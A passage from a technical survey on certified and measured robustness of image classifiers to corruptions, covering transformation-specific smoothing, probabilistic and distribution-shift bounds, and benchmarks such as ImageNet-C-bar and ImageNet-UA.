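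The guarantee assumes that the surface is flat, that nothing blocks the view and that the lens distortion is known. The formula holds for scenes of any shape if the camera only rotates. When the camera changes position, a hangar beside the runway shifts relative to the ground behind it, and the proof does not cover that shift.

### Transformation-specific smoothing

The methods so far analyse the network's internal computations, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs on randomly changed copies of the input. Ordinary smoothing adds random noise to every pixel, and its certificate covers an L2 ball. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) instead randomizes the corruption's parameters.

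Brightness is the simplest case. The smoothed classifier shifts the brightness of its input by many random amounts, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Shifting a picture by $\alpha$ and then by $\beta$ is the same as shifting it once by $\alpha + \beta$. So if the input already has a shift of $\alpha$, the network receives the same kinds of copies in different proportions. If the most common answer on the original input led by a large enough margin, this change in proportions cannot alter the result.

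For random shifts from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, suppose the network gives the leading answer with probability at least $p_A$ and any other answer with probability at most $p_B$. The answer is then guaranteed for all shifts smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations.

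The two-pixel network is right for any brightness shift below 0.15. If $\sigma = 0.1$, that threshold is 1.5 standard deviations, so a random shift falls below it with probability $p_A = 0.933$, and $R$ is 0.15. (This ignores the clipping of pixel values.) In practice, $p_A$ has to be estimated from a finite sample, which might only establish with high confidence that it is at least 0.91. $R$ would then be about 0.134.

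A TSS certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, which Li and colleagues set at 99.9%. They used 100,000 random copies per image for corruptions such as brightness. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, so the deployed system must also run the network many times for each image.

The same reasoning works for Gaussian blur, because two blurs in succession equal one stronger blur. The amount of blur can only be positive, and in this case an exponential distribution gives larger guaranteed ranges than a normal one.

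Rotation does not have this property, because each rotation mixes neighbouring pixels. Rotating a picture by 15° twice therefore gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30°. TSS instead rotates the picture to many angles across the range and uses ordinary pixel noise to certify an L2 ball around each rotated copy. It then uses a Lipschitz bound to compute how far a picture at any angle in between can be from the nearest copy. If that distance is smaller than the radius of every ball, the balls cover the whole range. On CIFAR-10, one configuration used 556 angles with 200 further checks in each gap.

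This made TSS the first method to give useful certificates for such corruptions on full-size ImageNet pictures. These are its results on 500 test images:

| Corruption | TSS certified | TSS under attack | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, variance up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
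| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The last two columns give the accuracy that remained after a search for the worst settings. TSS is a large improvement for brightness, contrast and blur. For rotation, its certified accuracy was 30.4%, but the smoothed classifier was right on only 46.2% of unrotated pictures, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network. The two did about equally well under rotation attacks, so TSS provides a proof for rotation but little gain in measured robustness. For scaling, the undefended network did better under attack.

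The amount of noise determines this trade-off. Halving the noise for rotation raised accuracy on clean pictures to 55.6% but cut the certified share to 9.8%. Doubling the noise lowered both accuracy and the certified share.

Li and colleagues also tested their classifiers on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C at the highest severity. They used the version trained and certified for a combination of blur, brightness, contrast and translation, and compared it with AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of altered pictures and provides no certificates.

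| Accuracy | Undefended | AugMix | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 53.9% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| Certified for the combination, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 58.2% |
| Certified for the combination, ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

TSS beat the undefended network on both benchmarks, but the method without certificates did better than TSS on ImageNet-C. Some of these corruptions were not new to TSS, since both benchmarks include brightness, contrast and several kinds of blur. The certificates do not cover snow or frost.

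### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The 2026 competition had 3,373 queries in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), and the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Stony Brook University researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The people who propose the benchmarks choose the networks, perturbation sets and time limits, so the 94% score applies only to this collection of benchmarks.

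The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Its size is a poor guide to how difficult its 18 queries were, because some let only one pixel change while others let all 150,528 input values change. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their input pixels could change by at most 1/255.

Accuracy figures for networks trained to be easy to verify are more informative. For one benchmark, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. These are the results for the standard-size networks, all for L∞ balls:

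| Data set and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Few queries timed out at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, so faster verifiers would barely raise the 35.49%. The network itself is the limit there.

The properties to be proved have become more varied. An object detector has to keep at least one correct box around an object while the pixels change. A network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts has to respond in the right direction when a sensor reading rises. A text classifier has to give the same answer throughout a region that contains many rewordings of a sentence. One benchmark covers camera movement in indoor scenes, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°,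 far smaller than the 10 cm and 1° in the runway study.

A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. One benchmark includes counterexamples hidden from ordinary searches, to catch verifiers that report a proof where none exists. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

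## Guarantees stated as probabilities or for a shifted population

A proof that a network is robust to simulated snow would have to cover every arrangement of thousands of random flakes. Even for the fire detector's blur, which had only four settings, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 62% of the images. Two weaker kinds of guarantee can cover corruptions like snow because they need only the network's outputs. One bounds how often the network fails on corruptions drawn at random from a stated distribution. The other bounds accuracy on every population of images within a stated distance of the tested population.

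### Counting failures in random draws

Suppose a network fails on a share $p$ of random corruptions. The probability that $n$ independent draws contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. If $p$ were greater than $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, this probability would be below $\delta$. After $n$ draws without a failure, an engineer can therefore state with confidence $1-\delta$ that

$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

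For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3, so 3,000 random draws without a failure bound the failure rate at 0.1%, enough to check a tolerance-based requirement with $\kappa = 0.1\%$. This works for a network of any size and requires no formula for the corruption, only a program or a camera that produces random examples.

One failure among the 3,000 draws raises the bound to about 0.16%. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million draws with no failures, and one in a billion takes 3 billion.

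The draws must be independent, and the network must not change in response to them, so an engineer who retrains the network after a failure needs new draws. If the draws are 3,000 snowfalls on one picture, the bound applies only to that picture. Drawing a new picture and a new snowfall each time makes the bound apply to the population as a whole, but a network can still satisfy it while failing in every snowfall on one picture in 2,000.

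### CC-Cert

Counting failures ignores how close the network came to failing. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, used this information to get much lower bounds from fewer draws. Their method works on one picture at a time:

1. Run the network on the original picture and let $d$ be half the lead of the most probable class over the runner-up.
2. Run it on randomly corrupted copies and record $Z$, the largest change in any class's probability. The prediction cannot change if $Z < d$.
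3. Bound the probability of a larger change with the inequality below, which holds for every $t > 0$.

$$\Pr[Z \ge d] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}}$$

The expectation is unknown, so CC-Cert estimates it with an average over 200 draws and picks the $t$ that gives the lowest bound. It repeats this 30 times, keeps the highest of these bounds and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

These are the results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 500 test images. The second column gives the share of images the network classified correctly at every setting on a grid.

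| Corruption | Correct on the grid | Failure rate certified below $10^{-4}$ | Failure rate certified below $10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| Contrast ±40% | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| Rotation ±10° | 73.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
| Gaussian blur, radius up to 3 | 12.2% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Scaling and brightness together | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Unlike TSS, CC-Cert applies to the original network rather than a smoothed version of it. Running CC-Cert took between one minute and about half an hour per CIFAR-10 image.

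A bound of $10^{-10}$ from 6,000 draws should raise suspicion, since seeing no failures in 6,000 draws only bounds the failure probability at 0.05%. The tighter bound relies on the assumption that the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about as large as its mean. If that holds, the bound is too low with probability less than one in a billion.

But the assumption can fail without any sign in the draws. Suppose $d = 0.42$, and $Z$ is 0.02 for almost all settings but 1 for one setting in 100,000. The true failure rate can be as high as $10^{-5}$. There is a 94% chance that none of the 6,000 draws includes a setting with $Z = 1$, in which case the method gives a bound below $10^{-17}$ at $t = 100$. The true standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about 316 times its mean.

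The last row of the table may contain such a case. If both figures come from the same 500 images, the grid search found a setting where the network fails on at least one image whose certified failure rate is below $10^{-10}$. For that image, either the failing region is extremely small or the bound is wrong.

### Importance splitting

Another way to estimate low failure rates is to split a rare failure into a series of more common events. Let $m$ again be the margin, which is negative when the network is wrong. Suppose that one corruption in 100 brings $m$ below 2, one in 100 of those brings it below 1, and one in 100 of those brings it below 0. The failure rate is then one in a million, but estimating each of the three probabilities takes only a few hundred or a few thousand draws.

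Drawing random corruptions whose margin is already below 2 is difficult. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, start with a small set of $N$ random corruptions. In each round, they discard the corruption with the highest margin and replace it with a copy of another one. They then make a few dozen small random changes to the copy, rejecting any that raise its margin to the discarded corruption's level, so the set gradually moves towards failure.

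With $N = 2$, each round typically multiplies the remaining probability by about 0.6. If 64 rounds pass without a failure, the method certifies a failure rate below $10^{-10}$, with at most a 1% chance of doing so when the true rate is higher. At 40 changes per round, the 64 rounds take about 2,600 runs of the network. Counting failures would take 46 billion runs for the same bound and confidence. Certifying a rate of $10^{-30}$ takes only 167 rounds, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of $1/p$.

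On ImageNet, with noise of up to 0.02 per pixel value, the method certified a failure rate below $10^{-15}$ for 81 of 100 images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. It needed about 1,500 runs and 34 seconds per image.

Tit and colleagues also compared their method with a complete verifier on 225 queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The verifier settled 219 queries, and the two methods agreed on 210 of them. In the other nine, the sampling method certified a failure rate below $10^{-50}$, but the verifier had rejected the property. Tit and colleagues explain that the failures were even rarer than that. I doubt this is the whole explanation.

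These networks have five inputs, so a cube that fills $10^{-50}$ of the input region has sides one ten-billionth as long as the region's. The random changes may never have reached the failures. The 1% limit assumes that each new corruption is independent of the others, which is exactly true only after infinitely many changes.

Splitting also needs a measure of how close the system is to failing. For a classifier, the margin can serve as this measure, but there is no obvious equivalent for a chatbot breaching a safety policy. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning such a measure from data.

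### When the corruptions in use differ from those sampled

All these bounds apply to the distribution that supplied the draws. Let $\omega$ be that distribution and $\omega'$ the one in use. If no setting is more than $r$ times as likely in use as in sampling, then

$$\Pr_{\theta\sim\omega'}[\text{failure}] \le r \cdot \Pr_{\theta\sim\omega}[\text{failure}]$$

because each failing setting contributes at most $r$ times as much as before. Suppose an engineer samples fog densities evenly between 0 and 0.3 and gets the 0.1% bound. On a mountain pass, 80% of the fog has a density between 0.2 and 0.3, spread evenly, and the rest is spread evenly below 0.2. That top range received a third of the draws, so $r = 0.8/(1/3) = 2.4$ and the bound rises to 0.24%.

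If 2% of the fog on the pass is thicker than 0.3, the network could fail in all of it, and the bound rises to about 2.2%. There is no bound for a corruption that was never sampled, such as frost on the lens.

The factor $r$ grows quickly with the number of settings. If ten independent settings can each be twice as likely in use as the guarantee assumes, $r$ can reach $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and a bound of 0.1% becomes useless because the adjusted bound exceeds 100%. Pixel noise is an extreme case. When each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image moves up or down independently, the probability that all of them move up is $2^{-3072}$, or about $10^{-925}$. A network's failure rate under such noise could therefore be far below $10^{-50}$ even if it fails under every uniform brightening.

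Since the distribution of perturbations in use is rarely known, Wang and colleagues search for the one that causes the most failures. They search a flexible family of distributions within an L∞ ball of radius 16/255. On the CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly without noise, its accuracy was 97.21% under uniform noise and 76.29% under the distribution they found.

The lower figure is still not a guaranteed minimum. The search that produced it let the noise depend on both the image and its label, but a search that let the noise depend only on the label found a distribution with an even lower accuracy, 64.88%. Letting the noise also depend on the image cannot raise the true minimum, so the first search must have missed worse distributions. Wang and colleagues also prove that with no restriction on the distribution, the minimum equals worst-case accuracy, so an engineer still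 has to justify which distributions to allow.

### Accuracy within a Wasserstein distance

A population guarantee replaces the list of corruptions with a limit on how far the images in use may differ from the tested ones. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) measures this difference with the *Wasserstein distance* $w$, which is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each image in the tested population with one of the same class in the new population.

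Their classifier adds random noise to each input and runs the network once, without the majority vote that TSS needs. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two images at distance $d$ and add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both. The two sets of noisy images overlap, so the network's accuracy on them can differ by at most the part that does not overlap, $\psi(d) = 2\Phi(d/2\sigma) - 1$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $z$.
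2. Across the whole population, accuracy can therefore change by at most the average of $\psi(d)$ over all pairs.
3. The function $\psi$ rises ever more slowly as $d$ grows, so this average is at most $\psi(w)$.

The result is

$$\text{accuracy in use} \;\ge\; \text{tested accuracy} - \psi(w)$$

where both accuracies include the random noise. A shift of $0.1\sigma$ costs at most 4.0 percentage points, a shift of $0.5\sigma$ at most 19.7, and a shift of $\sigma$ at most 38.3. The guarantee concerns the average, so a few images may change a lot if most barely change.

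As with TSS, the noise can be added to a corruption's settings instead of to the pixels. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue values by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$ and then rescale the image. Doubling red and halving green is a shift of size $\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma = 10$, one of the values they used, this shift lowers accuracy by at most 5.6 percentage points.

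Some kinds of randomisation remove the effect of a corruption completely. If the classifier rotates all hues by a random angle, an earlier hue shift does not change the distribution of its inputs. Kumar and colleagues certified an accuracy of 87.9% on CIFAR-10 for hue shifts of any size. For colour shifts, keeping one randomly chosen colour channel gave 87.1%.

These results cover only the named corruption. If no colour shift turns one image into another, the distance between them is infinite. A population in which even 1% of the images contain fog is therefore infinitely far from the tested population, and the bound guarantees nothing. To cover unnamed corruptions, the distance has to be finite between any two images, as the pixel-by-pixel L2 distance is.

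### How far away fog is

*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports the average L2 distance between clean CIFAR-10 images and their foggy versions. It is 2.81 at the lowest of the five severities, 5.54 at the second and 10.20 at the highest. Adding 0.1 to every pixel value also produces a distance of 5.54.

Even with $\sigma = 1$, which equals the full range of pixel values, Kumar and colleagues' formula allows a loss of 84 percentage points for the mildest fog and 99.4 points for the next severity. Limiting the loss to 10 points in the mildest fog would require noise with a standard deviation of about 11, which would leave almost nothing of the picture. Pairing the images differently could make the Wasserstein distance somewhat smaller than these averages, but the distance would have to be many times smaller to give a useful guarantee.

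If only one image in 50 has the mildest fog, the average distance falls to 0.056 and the certificate limits the loss in accuracy to 2.2 points. But changing one image in 50 can't lower accuracy by more than 2 points anyway, so the certificate guarantees nothing further.

According to the same 2021 paper, blur produces smaller average distances than fog, but the distance depends heavily on the picture. Blurring a clear sky changes almost nothing, while blurring one-pixel black and white stripes into uniform grey changes every value by 0.5, an L2 distance of 27.7. With $\sigma = 1$, keeping the loss below 20 points requires an average distance of about 0.5, equivalent to changing every value by about two of the 256 brightness levels.

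L2 distance is also a poor predictor of lost accuracy. Fog and brightness changes in the benchmark had similar L2 distances, but fog reduced accuracy much more. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points to learned measures such as DreamSim, a measure fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. A certificate based on such a measure would need random noise whose overlap shrinks slowly as the measured distance grows. Kumar and colleagues leave perceptual changes and weather to future work.

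### A bound for any classifier

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derived a population bound that needs no added noise and no distance between images. Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, an ETH Zurich thesis, presents it alongside TSS. The bound uses the *Hellinger distance*, which compares how likely each image is in the two populations. If $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the probability densities of a labelled image $z$, then

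$$H^2 = \frac{1}{2}\int \left(\sqrt{p(z)} - \sqrt{q(z)}\right)^2 dz$$

The distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no images in common.

The proof treats the square root of each density as a vector of length 1. The angle between the two vectors is $\arccos(1 - H^2)$. An error rate $e$ also corresponds to an angle, $\arcsin\sqrt{e}$, and a shift can increase it by at most the angle between the populations. For a tested error rate $e_0$, the error rate in use is therefore at most

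$$e_1 \le \sin^2\!\left(\arcsin\sqrt{e_0} + \arccos(1-H^2)\right)$$

as long as $H^2 \le 1 - \sqrt{e_0}$. (This is a shorter form of the formula in the paper.) Beyond that distance, the classifier could be wrong on every image.

The table gives the bound for a tested error rate of 5%. For comparison, it also gives the share of completely new images that would produce each distance, and the highest possible error rate if the rest of the population stays the same.

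| Hellinger distance | Bound on the error rate | Share of new images | Highest error with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 23.8% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| 0.3 | 36.9% | 17.2% | 21.3% |
| 0.5 | 66.0% | 43.8% | 46.6% |

The bound is higher than the last column because it also covers populations where the images the classifier already gets wrong become more common.

Weber and colleagues applied the bound to large networks, including an ImageNet classifier, and obtained the first useful certificates of this kind at that scale. They also tested it on a classifier trained on green digits from 0 to 4 and red digits from 5 to 9, which learned to rely on the colour. When they mixed in digits with the colours swapped, the bound stayed close to the measured error. For a classifier that gets every original digit right and every swapped one wrong, the bound equals the share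 of swapped digits.

If fog covers every image and no foggy image occurred in testing, the Hellinger distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Kumar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it still distinguishes a small change from a large one when the populations do not overlap.

### Measuring the distance before deployment

Both population bounds require an upper limit on the distance between the tested images and those in use. Weber and colleagues note that unlabelled images would in principle be enough to estimate this distance for covariate shifts, in which the images change but the rule for labelling them does not. However, they describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem.

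It is easier to show that the distance is too large. Suppose a program can tell old images from new ones with accuracy $a$ when there are equal numbers of each. Standard inequalities then give

$$H^2 \ge 1 - 2\sqrt{a(1-a)}$$

If the program tells the two populations apart with 90% accuracy, the distance between them is at least 0.63, and the bound for a classifier with a 5% tested error rate is at least 83%. At 99% accuracy, the bound is void. Even at 60% accuracy, when the program can barely tell them apart, the bound is at least 17%. If the program fails to tell them apart, that proves little, because a better program might succeed.

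Before deployment, an engineer usually has no images from the new population to compare. They could assume a limit on the shift from experience with similar sites, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption. Once labelled images from the new site are available, measuring accuracy on them is simpler than using either bound and gives a tighter answer.

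## What makes a corruption unforeseen and how robustness to it is measured

All the guarantees so far depend on someone having named the corruption or assumed a limit on how far new images differ from old ones. For other corruptions, engineers have to rely on tests, and they first have to decide what it means to test a network on a corruption nobody foresaw.

### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

Researchers use "unforeseen" in at least three senses. A corruption is *held out* if the developers did not train the network on it, *dissimilar* if nothing in the training data resembles it, and *unimagined* if nobody has thought of it.

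A corruption held out of training may still resemble the training data. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks on randomly altered pictures, a technique called *augmentation*. None of the alterations was motion blur, but networks trained on overlaid geometric changes did much better on motion-blurred pictures than a network trained on clean ones, because overlaid shifted copies of a picture look like blur. Training on colour changes did not produce this improvement.

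A benchmark can contain held-out and dissimilar corruptions but not ones nobody has imagined, because someone has to program or photograph each corruption before it can be tested. The nearest substitute is for one team to choose the corruptions and another to build the network without knowing them. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defines an unforeseen attack as one that is unknown to the designer of the defence and leaves the true label unchanged. Its example is advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

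A corruption can stop being unforeseen once it is published, because developers can then train on it or use it to choose between methods. If they compare twenty methods on a benchmark and keep the best, the benchmark has influenced the network even though its images were never in the training data. Here, a corruption therefore counts as unforeseen only if the specification does not cover it and nobody used it to train the network or to choose between methods.

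### Measuring similarity between corruptions

Mintun and colleagues wanted to know how much of the progress on ImageNet-C came from augmentations that happened to resemble its corruptions. Comparing pixels would not answer this, since two noise patterns can look alike and differ at every pixel. They instead compared the effects of the changes on a network trained without special augmentation. Let $h(x)$ be the values in that network's last hidden layer for picture $x$. The position of a change $t$ in *feature space* is its average effect on those values:

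$$F(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big]$$

An augmentation scheme produces many different changes, and so does a corruption. The *minimal sample distance* runs from the average position of the corruption to the nearest of the changes sampled from the scheme:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert F(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[F(c)] \big\rVert$$

$A$ is a sample of 100,000 changes from the scheme. Suppose feature space has two dimensions and the corruption's average position is (3, 0). If 99% of the scheme's changes lie at (0, 0) and 1% at (3, 1), the distance between the scheme's average and the corruption's average is about 2.97, but the minimal sample distance is 1.

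The nearest sample matters more than the average because networks learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. The distance between the averages grew steadily as the share of impulse noise fell, so it did not predict the error.

They then trained a CIFAR-10 network with every possible subset of nine common image changes, five geometric and four colour, which gave $2^9 = 512$ augmentation schemes. For each corruption, they ranked the schemes by distance and by error and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Schemes that included *solarize*, which inverts bright pixels, were closer to impulse noise, and networks trained with them made fewer errors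 on it. The same was true of schemes that included sideways shifts when the corruption was motion blur.

The correlation was poor for brightness, possibly because brightness varies so much between pictures that an average represents it badly. The 512 schemes are also less varied than you might expect from their number, since they all combine the same nine components.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should be smaller on dissimilar corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues programmed 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that hide part of the image. They assembled many candidate benchmarks from these and kept only those on which an ordinarily trained network had about the same error as on ImageNet-C. From the remaining candidates, they identified the ten corruptions that contributed most to the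 distance from ImageNet-C. These ten, at five severities each, make up ImageNet-C-bar. They fixed the procedure before looking at any results for the augmentation methods, so they could not have picked corruptions to make those methods look bad.

The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks. The last two columns show how far each method reduced the error compared with ordinary training.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-C-bar |
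|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, and AugMix, which mixes many kinds of change, perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C. But on the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses most of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half.

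Of five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation, three had a lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had errors 0.1 and 1.1 points higher. This is good evidence that the new benchmark is not simply harder.

Even an average over ten corruptions can depend heavily on one or two of them. All the augmentation methods improved on blue sample noise, which resembles impulse noise even though the distance measure placed the two far apart. Without blue sample noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have average errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, nearly the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training.

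Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to the training examples in ordinary machine learning, and corruptions to the test examples. By this analogy, ImageNet-C has 15 test examples. They recommend using one group of corruptions for development and a dissimilar group for the final test.

### Overlap scores

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured similarity by training instead of by features. Two corruptions overlap if training on either one helps with the other. Let $R_c^{m}$ be the accuracy of network $m$ on corruption $c$ divided by its accuracy on clean pictures. Network $m_1$ trains on corruption 1, $m_2$ trains on corruption 2, and $m_0$ trains only on clean pictures. The overlap score is

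$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1} - R_2^{m_0}}{R_2^{m_2} - R_2^{m_0}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2} - R_1^{m_0}}{R_1^{m_1} - R_1^{m_0}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction divides the gain from training on the other corruption by the gain from training on the corruption itself. Suppose $m_0$ scores 0.5 on both corruptions and each specialised network scores 0.9 on the corruption it was trained on. If $m_1$ scores 0.7 on corruption 2 and $m_2$ scores 0.6 on corruption 1, the overlap is $\frac{1}{2}(0.2/0.4 + 0.1/0.4)$, or 0.375. An overlap of 1 means that, on average, training on the other corruption helps as much as training on the corruption itself.

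Within ImageNet-C, the three kinds of noise overlap strongly with each other. The broader group of corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlap strongly. Two different network designs gave very similar scores.

A benchmark with so much overlap in one area counts some abilities several times. Laugros and colleagues put the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation in one group and the other seven corruptions in another. ANT, which trains on noise chosen to be difficult, lowered the corruption error by 21 points in the first group and by only 5 in the second. DeepAugment lowered it by 22 and 10 points.

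They also found two simple corruptions that had no overlap with any of the 15. One covers a frame around the edge of the picture with uniform brightness, and the other covers a square. ANT and DeepAugment did worse on both than an ordinary ResNet-50. On the covered square, for example, ANT raised the corruption error from 63 to 71. A sticker on a camera lens might have a similar effect, which a good ImageNet-C score would not rule out.

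An overlap score is more direct evidence than a distance in feature space, but it requires training a network for each corruption. Neither measure can be computed for a corruption nobody has thought of.

### Worst-case tests on held-out corruptions

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar measure average-case robustness. Kang and colleagues introduced ImageNet-UA to measure worst-case robustness to corruptions left out of training, and Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote the paper under the same title with a larger set of attacks. In the later version, each attack $A$ defines a perturbation set $S^A(x)$ with a limited range of settings, and an optimiser searches that set for a picture that the network gets wrong. The score, called UA2, is the average accuracy over the attacks:

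$$\text{UA2} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

where $\varepsilon_A$ limits the strength of attack $A$. Developers may not train on the attacks that count towards the score. There are eight of these core attacks:

- *Snow* adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes.
- *Pixel* averages the colours within blocks and adjusts how strongly it does so in each block.
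- *Elastic* warps the picture.
- *JPEG* changes the picture's compressed form instead of its pixels.
- *Glitch* splits the picture into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within them.
- *Kaleidoscope* lays coloured polygons over the picture.
- *Wood* overlays patterns of concentric rings.
- *Gabor* covers the picture with a striped kind of noise.

Eleven more attacks are available for tuning a defence or for a fuller test.

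Optimising the corruption settings instead of choosing them at random lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy on the eight corruptions from 55.2% to 1.6%. The two kinds of test can also rank networks in opposite orders. AugMix lowered the ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 65.7% but reached a UA2 of only 3.5%, whereas adversarial training on an L2 ball raised the error to 89.0% but also raised UA2 to 13.9%.

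Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether the attacks preserve the right answer by asking four people to choose the class of each clean or attacked picture. The majority chose correctly for 95.4% of clean pictures and an average of 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, with 80.2% classified correctly and 16% judged corrupted or ambiguous, so part of a network's failure rate on Glitch comes from pictures that people can't classify either.

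The following results use an L∞ radius of 4/255 for the third column.

| Network | Clean | L∞ attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on an L∞ ball of 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on an L∞ ball of 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

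The undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely against L∞ changes but has almost twice the UA2 of the defended ResNet-50, so L∞ robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fairly good unforeseen score. L∞ training can still help, since it raised the ResNet-50's own UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0%. The gap between the two networks may also reflect their differences in design, size and training data.

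The averages also obscure total failures on individual corruptions. ConvNeXt-V2-large classified 39.1% of images correctly under Elastic and 0.0% under JPEG. An operator whose camera compresses its images would care more about the 0.0% than about the 19.2% average.

Like any attack, these searches give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. When Kaufmann and colleagues used a stronger set of L∞ attacks on DINOv2, its accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%. The core attacks use the same basic optimiser as the weaker L∞ attack, so DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7% may also be too high.

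### Too much training on one kind of change

The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA used six attacks and a different score. For each attack, it summed a network's accuracy over six strengths, then divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training on that attack could achieve at those strengths. A score of 42 means the network reached 42% of the accuracy possible with advance knowledge of the attack. Kang and colleagues used several strengths because results at a single strength can be misleading. For example, a network trained on an L2 ball seemed to resist mild warping but failed under stronger warping.

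They trained networks on L∞ balls of increasing radius, using 100 ImageNet classes:

| L∞ radius in training | Clean accuracy | Score on L∞ attacks | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
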